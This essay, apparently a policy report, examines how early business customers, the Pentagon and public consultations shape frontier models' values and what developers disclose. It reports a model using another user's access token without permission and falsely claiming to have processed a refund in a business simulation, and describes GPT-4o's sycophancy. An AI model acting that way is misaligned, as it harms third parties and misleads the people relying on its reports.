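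Published rules would make such pressure easier to resist. Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would score very low on the first measure. A shared scale could help a government decide when to withdraw a model and help a developer contest the decision, but it would not settle who should get the next model first.

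## Whose preferences reach the model

Who uses a model first matters to everyone else if those users' preferences become part of its normal behaviour. Here, a model's values are its stable tendencies to act, refuse, defer, flatter or warn in particular situations.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to cancel a phone contract that also covers his mother's line. The agent could cancel it at once, ask whether she knows, warn that she may lose her number, or decline. No option is neutral, since asking wastes his time if she has already agreed, and cancelling may lose her the number if she hasn't. Training will have made one of these responses the usual one, even if the developer never thought about phone contracts.

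A model's values are distinct from its ability, and an agent that can't operate a phone company's website never gets to make the choices there that would show its values. Early customers often praise values and ability together, which makes their comments hard to interpret.

### The early customers with names

The names of some businesses that tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are public. They include the four companies in Anthropic's article on Opus 4.6. Verdict also quotes GitHub's chief product officer on early testing of that model, and Pulse 2.0's *Claude Opus 4.6 Adds 1M-Token Context Window* reprints praise from Notion. OpenAI quoted Notion and Inditex, the fashion group that owns Zara, about GPT-5.

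| Company | Business | Home country | Tested early |
|---|---|---|---|
| bolt.new | App building | United States | Opus 4.6 |
| Lovable | App building | Sweden | Opus 4.6 |
| GitHub | Storing and writing code | United States | Opus 4.6 |
| Cursor | Writing code | United States | GPT-5 |
| Windsurf | Writing code | United States | GPT-5 |
| Vercel | Building and hosting websites | United States | GPT-5 |
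| Manus | AI agents | Singapore | GPT-5 |
| Notion | Notes and documents | United States | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 |
| Harvey | Legal software | United States | GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 |
| Shopify | Software for online shops | Canada | GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 |
| Box | File storage | United States | GPT-5.2 |
| Zoom | Video meetings | United States | GPT-5.2 |
| Inditex | Clothing | Spain | GPT-5 |

Nine of the 13 companies on the list are American, and all but Inditex mainly sell software or online services. Nearly half make tools for building software. The list includes no school, hospital, charity, trade union or consumer group, and no company from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia.

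These are mostly companies that a developer chose to quote, so they may not be typical. The nearly 200 partners that tested GPT-5.5 could be far more varied. Sometimes the partners' country is public even when their names are withheld. The New Indian Express reported that the partners in the GPT-5.6 preview were all based in the United States, although their overseas employees could also use the model.

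Adding more companies would still leave out most of the people a model affects. Shopify's engineers can report how well a model writes software for online shops, but they aren't the shoppers who will dispute refunds with a customer-service agent. Similarly, Harvey's lawyers are not their clients or the opposing parties in a case. Developers have recruited more widely when they wanted specific knowledge, as OpenAI did with its physicians and the volunteers in Iceland. But OpenAI chose the subjects in advance, and it didn't ask the volunteers about other matters, such as how often an agent should stop for permission.

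### Acting without asking

Early customers seem to agree most about autonomy. In Anthropic's article, Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin said that Opus 4.6 was more autonomous, "which is core to Lovable's values", and that people shouldn't be "micromanaging AI". Shopify's Paulo Arruda got far more than he had asked for and was pleased that the model "anticipated my next ask and just did it". When Anthropic introduced its partners' comments on the launch page, the first quality it mentioned was the model's "propensity to work autonomously without hand-holding".

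OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in much the same way six months earlier, calling it more proactive at finishing ambitious tasks "without pausing for your go-ahead". Cursor liked that GPT-5 could finish complex jobs, and Notion recommended it for complex tasks that a customer needs "solved in one shot". Theo Browne similarly complained that GPT-6.2 kept interrupting him with questions.

These customers' view is understandable. Lovable's users describe an app and expect to receive one, and many of them presumably couldn't answer a technical question from the model. A company that sells automation also delivers less of it whenever its software stops to ask a question.

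Some of this praise is about ability. When Lovable's Alexandre Pesant noticed "a difference in autonomy", he was describing a model that could open a browser and test its own work. Ben Lafferty of Shopify said he could hand over longer and longer tasks. Few people would object to either. Arruda's example is different because the model guessed what he wanted and did it without checking with him. OpenAI combined the two in its advertisement by also promising that GPT-5 could handle "high complexity".

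The same readiness to act can harm people who had no part in the request. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic noted some "overly agentic" behaviour in the model. In one test, researchers asked it to submit a change to a project on GitHub without giving it the necessary credentials. It found another user's access token and used it without permission. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a business for a year, Opus 4.6 made a profit of $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for the previous best model. It achieved this partly by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't.

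An early customer might never notice such behaviour, because the person who asked for the change on GitHub gets it and the business owner sees a higher profit. The behaviour harms the owner of the token and the customer who didn't get a refund, and neither of them was testing the model.

Early customers may misjudge even what they are well placed to see. Lafferty found that Opus 4.6 followed instructions significantly better, but Artificial Analysis found that it did worse than Opus 4.5 on an instruction-following test. Both could be right, because the test's instructions may differ from those a Shopify engineer gives.

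None of this proves that early customers caused the trait. Anthropic's customers had the model for only a few days, so they were probably reacting to behaviour it already had. Anthropic then chose which comments to publish, and because it sells agents, it had its own reasons to advertise autonomy.

Developers' own staff probably share the preference. Anthropic tests every new model first on its own work, and its engineers write code with Claude every day. They observed that Opus 4.6 concentrated on the hardest parts of a task "without being told to" and stayed productive over longer sessions. If outside programmers and the company's own like the same behaviour, its presence in the model doesn't show whose opinion counted. Benchmarks that score only finished tasks also favour this behaviour, because a model gets no credit for asking a sensible question.

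The case for customers' influence is stronger with GPT-5, because OpenAI says it trained that model on coding tasks in collaboration with early testers. But OpenAI does not describe any feedback about when the model should ask permission. A developer could settle the matter by publishing how often successive checkpoints asked before acting and when partners saw each one. If the rate fell only after partners complained about interruptions, that would be good evidence that they influenced the model.

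### Measuring whose opinions models reflect

Researchers have studied the related question of whose opinions a model expresses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults. They recorded the probability a model assigned to each answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of the public and of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, religion or income.

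Their comparison measures how far probability has to move along the scale of answers to turn one spread into the other:

similarity = 1 - D/(N-1)

Here N is the number of possible answers and D is the average number of steps moved. In a hypothetical example, a question has four answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal". The public divides evenly among them, but the model always picks "a great deal". A quarter of the probability must move three steps, a quarter two steps and a quarter one step, so D is 0.25 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5. The similarity is 1 - 1.5/3, or 0.5. The model's answer is as common among the public as any other, but it represents the public badly because it leaves out the three quarters who chose a different answer.

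Santurkar and colleagues found large gaps between the opinions expressed in models' answers and those of the American public. Training on human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, well-educated and better-off people. The models poorly reflected the views of some groups, including older and widowed people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the gaps. Those models are long out of date, and a multiple-choice answer may not predict what a model says in conversation, let alone how an agent acts on someone's behalf.

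For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited people from many countries, asked them about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, and had them talk to a range of models and score the answers. Because each score is linked to the person who gave it, other researchers can see how the results change with the make-up of the group. Which models score highest depends partly on who is included. Similarly, when a developer picks a checkpoint on the advice of a dozen software companies, the choice could depend on which companies it asked.

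Zhang, Milli and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset, which they describe in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They surveyed representative samples of people in several countries and compared their preferences with the answers of leading models. People differed from one another much more than the models did.

They also found a problem with the usual way of collecting preferences. Reviewers normally choose between answers from a single model, and these tend to be alike. If both answers cancel the phone contract at once, a reviewer who wanted the agent to ask first can't record that preference, however carefully the developer selected the reviewers. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted a model to write different answers. This helped training methods capture how people's preferences differ, and they collected the dataset's comparisons this way. By this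 reasoning, inviting a school or a charity to try two nearly identical checkpoints wouldn't do much good.

These studies measure opinions and preferred answers, not what early customers contribute. But they cast doubt on whether a small group of similar people can represent everyone else.

### Claude Gov

Governments have a lot of money and unusual needs, so they are a useful test of how far a developer will go for a customer. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (June 2025) introduced models for agencies that work with classified information. Anthropic said it had built them on "direct feedback from our government customers". Among other things, the models refuse less often when handling classified material and can work in more of the languages and dialects that matter to these agencies.

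This is an unusually open statement that customers' feedback affected what a model refuses to do. Anthropic doesn't say which agency asked for what, or how much less often the models refuse. The change applied to a separate product that only these customers could use, so their feedback did not necessarily alter the Claude everyone else uses.

Anthropic also relaxed its rules for the Pentagon. By January 2026, its Pentagon policy had fewer restrictions than its commercial one, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon policy allowed offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

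Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool can't block anything. Anthropic can't change a model or shut it down after delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before they approve it, so the Pentagon can turn down a model it doesn't like.

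The court also described a 2025 case involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. When Anthropic heard about this, it worked with the government and its partners to allow uses that suited the agency's mission. Anthropic was responding to a specific problem found by one customer, though the model was already on general release.

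### The two refusals

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), it argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. It added that, as far as it knew, the two limits had never affected a government mission.

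Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave further reasons in emails to the Pentagon, including that Claude might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended". A Shopify engineer had liked it when a model did more than he asked, but in surveillance the same behaviour could mean searching the records of people nobody had told it to investigate.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24, 2026, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use an emergency law, the Defense Production Act, to make it provide its models without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the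 Pentagon.

The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) nevertheless promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition.

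The Pentagon objected to Claude's values as well as Anthropic's terms of use. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that Claude models "pollute" the supply chain because they have a "different policy preference" built into them, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He pointed to Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic would. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Mondaq's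 *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law covers risks from "any person", and that the judges did not think it required hostile intent. They accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company can't access the model afterwards.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that part of the evidence was Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was probably the CDC incident. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the judges for relying on refusals that Anthropic had already resolved. It also warns that other suppliers could face the same treatment for setting conditions on their work.

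The decision was two to one, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

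If the ruling stands, a developer that wants military contracts will have a reason to train its models to refuse less. It could do that in a separate government model, as Anthropic did, or in the one it sells to everybody.

The dispute shows that a developer can refuse even a very powerful customer. But Anthropic decided which two limits mattered without relying on a public vote or outside body, and it had already given up most of the others. Its refusal also did not stop the Pentagon from buying AI elsewhere.

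### Should a shared model follow its first customers?

The argument against following early customers' preferences is that one model serves many people who never agreed to its defaults. The first customers are few and similar to one another, and they see the model from a business's point of view. If the developer builds their preferences into the shared model, everyone else has to live with defaults that suit those businesses. As the worked example of reward-model training showed, early customers can have this effect without being a majority.

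In *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt make a philosophical case for more varied feedback. They argue that relying on a narrow group makes a model less accurate as well as less fair, because people in different positions notice different mistakes. An organisation, for example, will learn more about its weaknesses from staff at every level than from top management alone. In primatology, explanations of social hierarchy focused on males until more women entered the field and noticed females' active role.

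The paper responds to the objection that including more people's moral values will make a model less objective. It argues that values are already involved, because whoever decides how much evidence is enough to accept a claim has to weigh the harm of being wrong, and people weigh that harm differently. The paper offers no measurements, but the GitHub test illustrates the point well. Whether using a borrowed access token counts as a clever solution or a violation depends on whether anyone thinks to ask the token's owner.

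The argument that early customers know the work best is persuasive when they are judging a model's ability, since a lawyer can spot a wrong citation that a random member of the public would miss. It is less persuasive for defaults that affect other people. Knowing how to run an online shop doesn't give someone special authority over how much an agent should tell the shop's customers.

Defenders of early access can also argue that developers filter the requests they receive. Anthropic certainly did so with the Pentagon's demands, and suffered greatly for it. But most filtering happens in private, and the people who do it want to sell to the customers making the requests. They may also share those customers' preferences, as Anthropic's engineers probably do on autonomy. Filtering can also fail, as OpenAI's did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

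The best reply may be that defaults matter less if users can easily adjust the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 has low, medium and high settings for answer length, which a user's explicit instructions override. Opus 4.6 has four effort levels. Users can also tell an agent to ask before it deletes, buys or sends anything.

Adjustment works well for length but less well for permission. The settings for length and effort are for developers who build on the model, so people who use a finished app often can't change them. Neither setting controls when an agent should ask for permission. A written instruction helps only if the user foresees the problem and the model follows it. Adjustment also doesn't help third parties. The son with the shared phone contract can tell the agent to ask him first, but his mother can't give it instructions.

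A developer could let early customers decide how the model behaves in their own products, because they know the work and are accountable to their users. The developer would need to consult a much wider group, and show them meaningfully different answers, when setting the defaults for everyone else, especially for actions that affect people outside the conversation.

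## Public input, written rules and disclosure

A developer can ask the public to help shape its model's defaults. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, had about 1,000 Americans help write the rules for a chatbot.

### A constitution from the public

The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The model critiques and revises its own answers, then picks the better of two answers according to a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices replace comparisons by human reviewers, so a rule written by the public can be used directly in training.

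In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race because the company did not track it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. This excluded people who might encounter a model only when a bank or shop used one to deal with them.

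Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, and they contributed 1,127. The researchers wrote another 21 as starting material, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, although an agent with access to email would have one.

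Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Group A was nearly twice as large as group B, so it could have won any ordinary vote. Under this formula, a statement that all of group A supports and all of group B rejects scores zero. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which required at least 72.3% support in each group, and about 85% in each if support was equal.

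The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula works well when the two groups disagree with each other, but it doesn't protect a small minority spread across both. If 10% of each group rejects a statement and everyone else accepts it, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and becomes a rule.

The researchers, not the participants, set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They also merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

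Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, a controlled comparison that OpenAI's published work with physicians lacks. The two models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it gave evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

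Helpfulness ratings from people who compared the models did not differ significantly. The standard model scored 22 points higher on a second rating, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this rating "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in a table, so it is unclear which model did better on it.

The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public one. But according to the Claude 3 model card, released in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights drawn from this research. This is a clearer example of outsiders influencing a released model than any involving an early customer, although it covers only one principle.

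### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each request and gave reasons.

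OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, then compared its rankings with the participants'. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. This may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that the model could therefore have favoured popular answers regardless of the Spec.

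Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants largely agreed with the Spec's principle that a model should avoid overstepping. This may be compatible with early customers' enthusiasm for autonomy, because participants were judging written answers while customers were using agents on their own projects.

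OpenAI tried two ways of turning the responses into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted amendments and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the amendments. The researcher worked out that participants wanted models to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals alongside product plans, safety policy and risks the survey could not measure. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so it can't be sure it interpreted their responses correctly.

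A vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), reproduces the wording of one change OpenAI adopted in its Model Spec. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and clarifies that this applies to any topic, politician or party.

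OpenAI did not adopt two larger changes that many participants wanted. It refused to have the model tailor political content more closely to its audience because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it also postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product development.

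Both decisions are defensible, especially since the participants judged answers one at a time and did not have to consider children's safety or mass manipulation. But the documented change that the public won was a clarification, and the company still decided the harder questions. OpenAI was nevertheless more open about public input than it is about customer input, because readers can see some of what the public wanted and did not get.

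### Newer consultations

OpenAI returned to the survey in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which turned the participants' reasons into rubrics for 986 requests. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. Another criterion was a clear, one-sided answer, which participants on average rated as something to avoid.

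The researchers had to decide how much each criterion should count. In the full version of the rubrics, they used

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate at 8 gets a weight of 16, twice the weight of one that a single person rates at 8. Counting everyone equally would have been just as easy to defend, and would have made it 16 times the weight.

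In a follow-up study, 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part in the original survey, ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Participants preferred the answer with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a diagnostic and warn that a higher score is not always better. If OpenAI also used such scores as rewards, public preferences would affect the trained model in the same way as paid reviewers' comparisons do.

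Other companies have consulted the public about AI agents, where early customers' preferences are clearest. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a November 2025 forum with a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the six companies involved: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents Shopify and Lovable were testing.

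The Stanford lab's forums are more demanding than a survey. At a similar event on AI wearables (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026), participants discussed proposals in small groups and questioned experts with competing views. An automated moderator managed the speaking queue and encouraged quiet people to talk. Participants could therefore hear about trade-offs that OpenAI's survey left out.

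The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a related survey in which the organisation asked people how much they would trust agents and how they would trade convenience against oversight. The organisation plans to run its surveys permanently. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, Cohere and the British and American government institutes have used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. The results have thus influenced what people measure, but there is no documented case of them changing a model.

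### Can behaviour documents limit partners' influence?

A behaviour document would limit what partners can change if the developer refused to train on feedback that conflicted with it. OpenAI has a similar policy. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it treats training that teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec as a serious bug, then corrects either the model's behaviour or the Spec. OpenAI could therefore still adopt a partner's preference if it decided that the written rule was wrong, though the public could at least see the new wording.

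The Spec contains hard rules, which businesses and users cannot override, and defaults, which they can. The hard rules should prevent a customer from getting help with a bomb. But customers mostly complain about interruptions, tone and unclear summaries, which defaults cover. The guidance on agents balances aims such as minimising irreversible actions and avoiding bad surprises against finishing the task quickly and effectively. A company that wants fewer questions and a user who wants more could both cite this guidance.

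Anthropic's current constitution for Claude dates from January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company states that the document plays "a crucial role in our training process". Unlike Anthropic's earlier short list of principles, it explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways.

The legal analysis *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes how the constitution ranks instructions. Anthropic's come first, then those of operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then those of users. This ranking applies to instructions Claude receives while it works. It does not cover how much weight Anthropic's staff should give a complaint from Shopify when they train the next checkpoint.

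Outsiders have commented on both documents, though each company decided the final text. OpenAI accepts public feedback on the Spec, and pilot studies with about 1,000 people led to some of the changes announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. In the constitution, Askell and colleagues thank external reviewers as a group and list several Claude models as co-authors.

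It is hard to check whether a model follows such a document. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their models obeyed the constitutions. In February 2025, *C3AI* noted that nobody had investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. OpenAI has since released Model Spec Evals, a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, partly because it judged older models against rules written after their release.

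These tests can show that a model breaks a rule, but not who influenced it to do so. They would be more useful for tracing that influence if OpenAI ran them before and after each round of partner feedback and published both sets of results.

Claude's constitution is probably harder to test. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic wants its models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Broad principles should help in situations nobody foresaw, but two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer shows good judgement.

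### Why feedback can outweigh a written rule

OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users. The rule did not prevent the flattery, because the update's training also rewarded answers that users liked.

Consulting more people about the rule would not necessarily have helped, because someone can support honesty as a principle and still click thumbs-up on a flattering answer. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Stanford researchers, in which participants found sycophantic answers more trustworthy and were more likely to return to the AI that gave them. Reward signals often record what people enjoyed in the moment, which can differ from what they would say in a public consultation about how a model should behave.

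Written rules are weakest where they allow several answers. For example, the agent could cancel a shared phone contract at once or first ask whether the user's mother knows. If business partners score cancelling one point higher, and the developer gives their feedback a weight of 0.3, cancelling leads by 0.3 points when the written rules favour neither answer. With β = 0.5 and a model that starts out equally likely to do either, training makes it cancel at once 65% of the time. If a clear rule about other people's accounts adds one point to the score for asking, cancelling trails by 0.7 points and the model cancels at once only 20% of the time.

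In this invented example, the partners' feedback is the same in both cases, so a consultation can make a large difference if it produces a specific rule and the developer scores answers against it. A vague rule such as "Be respectful" would probably not separate the two answers at all. The developer could also cancel out the benefit by giving partners' feedback more weight, and the public would not see this in the document.

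Huang and colleagues did not test this kind of conflict. Both of their models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, and the public did not help choose the people who gave it. A useful next experiment would be to train models on the public constitution, vary the share of helpfulness feedback that comes from businesses, and measure how quickly the written principles lose their effect as that share rises.

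Partners also benefit from timing. A public consultation takes months and usually deals with models in general, while an early customer can point to a specific fault in the checkpoint that is about to ship. Few members of the public know enough about an unreleased model to object to the fix.

### What developers have to disclose

System cards give much more information about safety tests than about customers. The GPT-5.5 card gives the number of early-access partners, but not what kinds of organisation they were or which complaints OpenAI acted on. OpenAI published aggregate statistics on the people in its collective alignment survey, and it could use the same format for its partners.

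The law adds little disclosure about early customers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Early customers are not evaluators in this sense, so a developer can comply without mentioning them.

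The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. For the most capable models, developers must also document how they fine-tuned the model and what adversarial testing they did. The EU's AI Office can request those records and could use them to ask about partners' influence, but the public would not see the answer. The Act does not require developers to list the customers who commented on a checkpoint.

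The US Federal Trade Commission's advertising guides on endorsements, revised in 2023, include early access to a product among the benefits that an endorser may need to disclose. A launch page that introduces a company as an early tester probably partly satisfies the guides. But they cover praise in advertisements, so they don't apply to a private complaint that led a lab to change its model.

### Naming partners and logging changes

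Labs could compile a list of partners with almost no effort. Publishing it would let readers see which industries and countries had a chance to comment, and whether the same companies return for every model. Over several launches, the lists might also show whether a company lost its place after criticising a model in public.

Some customers would object to being on a published list because it could reveal a product they had not announced. Developers would probably object too, since competitors could use the list to approach their best customers. Publishing the list three months after general release would address much of both objections. Security is a better reason for secrecy in a programme such as Project Glasswing, where attackers could use a list to learn which organisations were repairing serious flaws. In that case the developer could publish totals by industry, country and size instead.

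Partners' names alone would not show their influence, so a developer would also need to keep a log of changes made at their request. A hypothetical entry might read: "Four legal and two retail customers reported that the model sent emails without permission. We added training examples. Unapproved emails fell from 8% to 2% of test runs." Such an entry would describe the fault, the response and the result without naming anyone. The log should also include requests the developer refused, as OpenAI's list of recommendations from its gpt-oss assessors did.

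Such a log would take more work than a list of names. Several customers may report the same fault, and a developer may change many things in one round of training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Staff would have to test each change separately or admit that they don't know which one worked. Labs could fairly refuse to publish details of their training methods or unfixed security flaws. Customers might also fear that an entry would make their own product look bad.

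A log of requests would not include influence that nobody asked for, such as the effect of thousands of business users' ratings on a reward model. Labs should therefore publish roughly what share of their human feedback comes from businesses, paid reviewers and ordinary users. A developer could also leave an awkward request out of the log, so someone independent would need to compare it with internal records. Embedded assessors are the obvious candidates, though they would need wider access to staff messages than OpenAI has given them so far.

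### Separating customers from assessors

Favourable safety assessments would be easier to trust if a rule barred organisations from doing other significant business with the developers whose models they assess. Evaluators ask for something similar in their open letter on embedded assessment. Accenture and Anthropic would have reason to object because they have a joint business group, and small assessors that rely on developers for money or credits might too.

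The main drawback of banning customers from any safety testing would be lost expertise, because a ban would discourage reports like Amazon's on Claude Fable 5. It would be better to let customers report whatever they find, while the developer discloses its business ties to them and does not count their work as an independent assessment.

### Choosing some testers by lot

A developer could also give some early access places to randomly chosen members of the public, to learn how the model works for people no employee thought to invite. A group of 200 software companies could miss a fault that affects 5% of the public, but a random group of 60 people would have about a 95% chance of including someone it affects, since 0.95^60 is about 0.05.

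An affected person may still miss the fault, so testers would need realistic tasks and enough time. They would also need pay, because otherwise those who accepted would mostly be people with free time and an interest in AI. Huang and colleagues' experience suggests that people new to AI would also need some instruction. Screening them out would be cheaper but would defeat the purpose of including affected people.

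Labs are likely to object that strangers will leak screenshots and that three days before a launch is too late to train them. To address this, labs could recruit a standing panel in advance, replace a third of its members each year, and have them use the model on supervised computers. Panel members would test the version with safeguards, so they would not need access to dangerous abilities. A developer could hold a separate draw for organisations, open to schools, charities and small businesses that had passed a basic security check.

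A developer can add a panel of 60 people without removing any customers, so existing partners would keep their places. It should show the panel at least two versions that behave differently, for example one that asks before acting on someone else's account and one that does not. If the panel and the business customers preferred different versions, the developer would have to choose between them before launch and could record the reason in its log.
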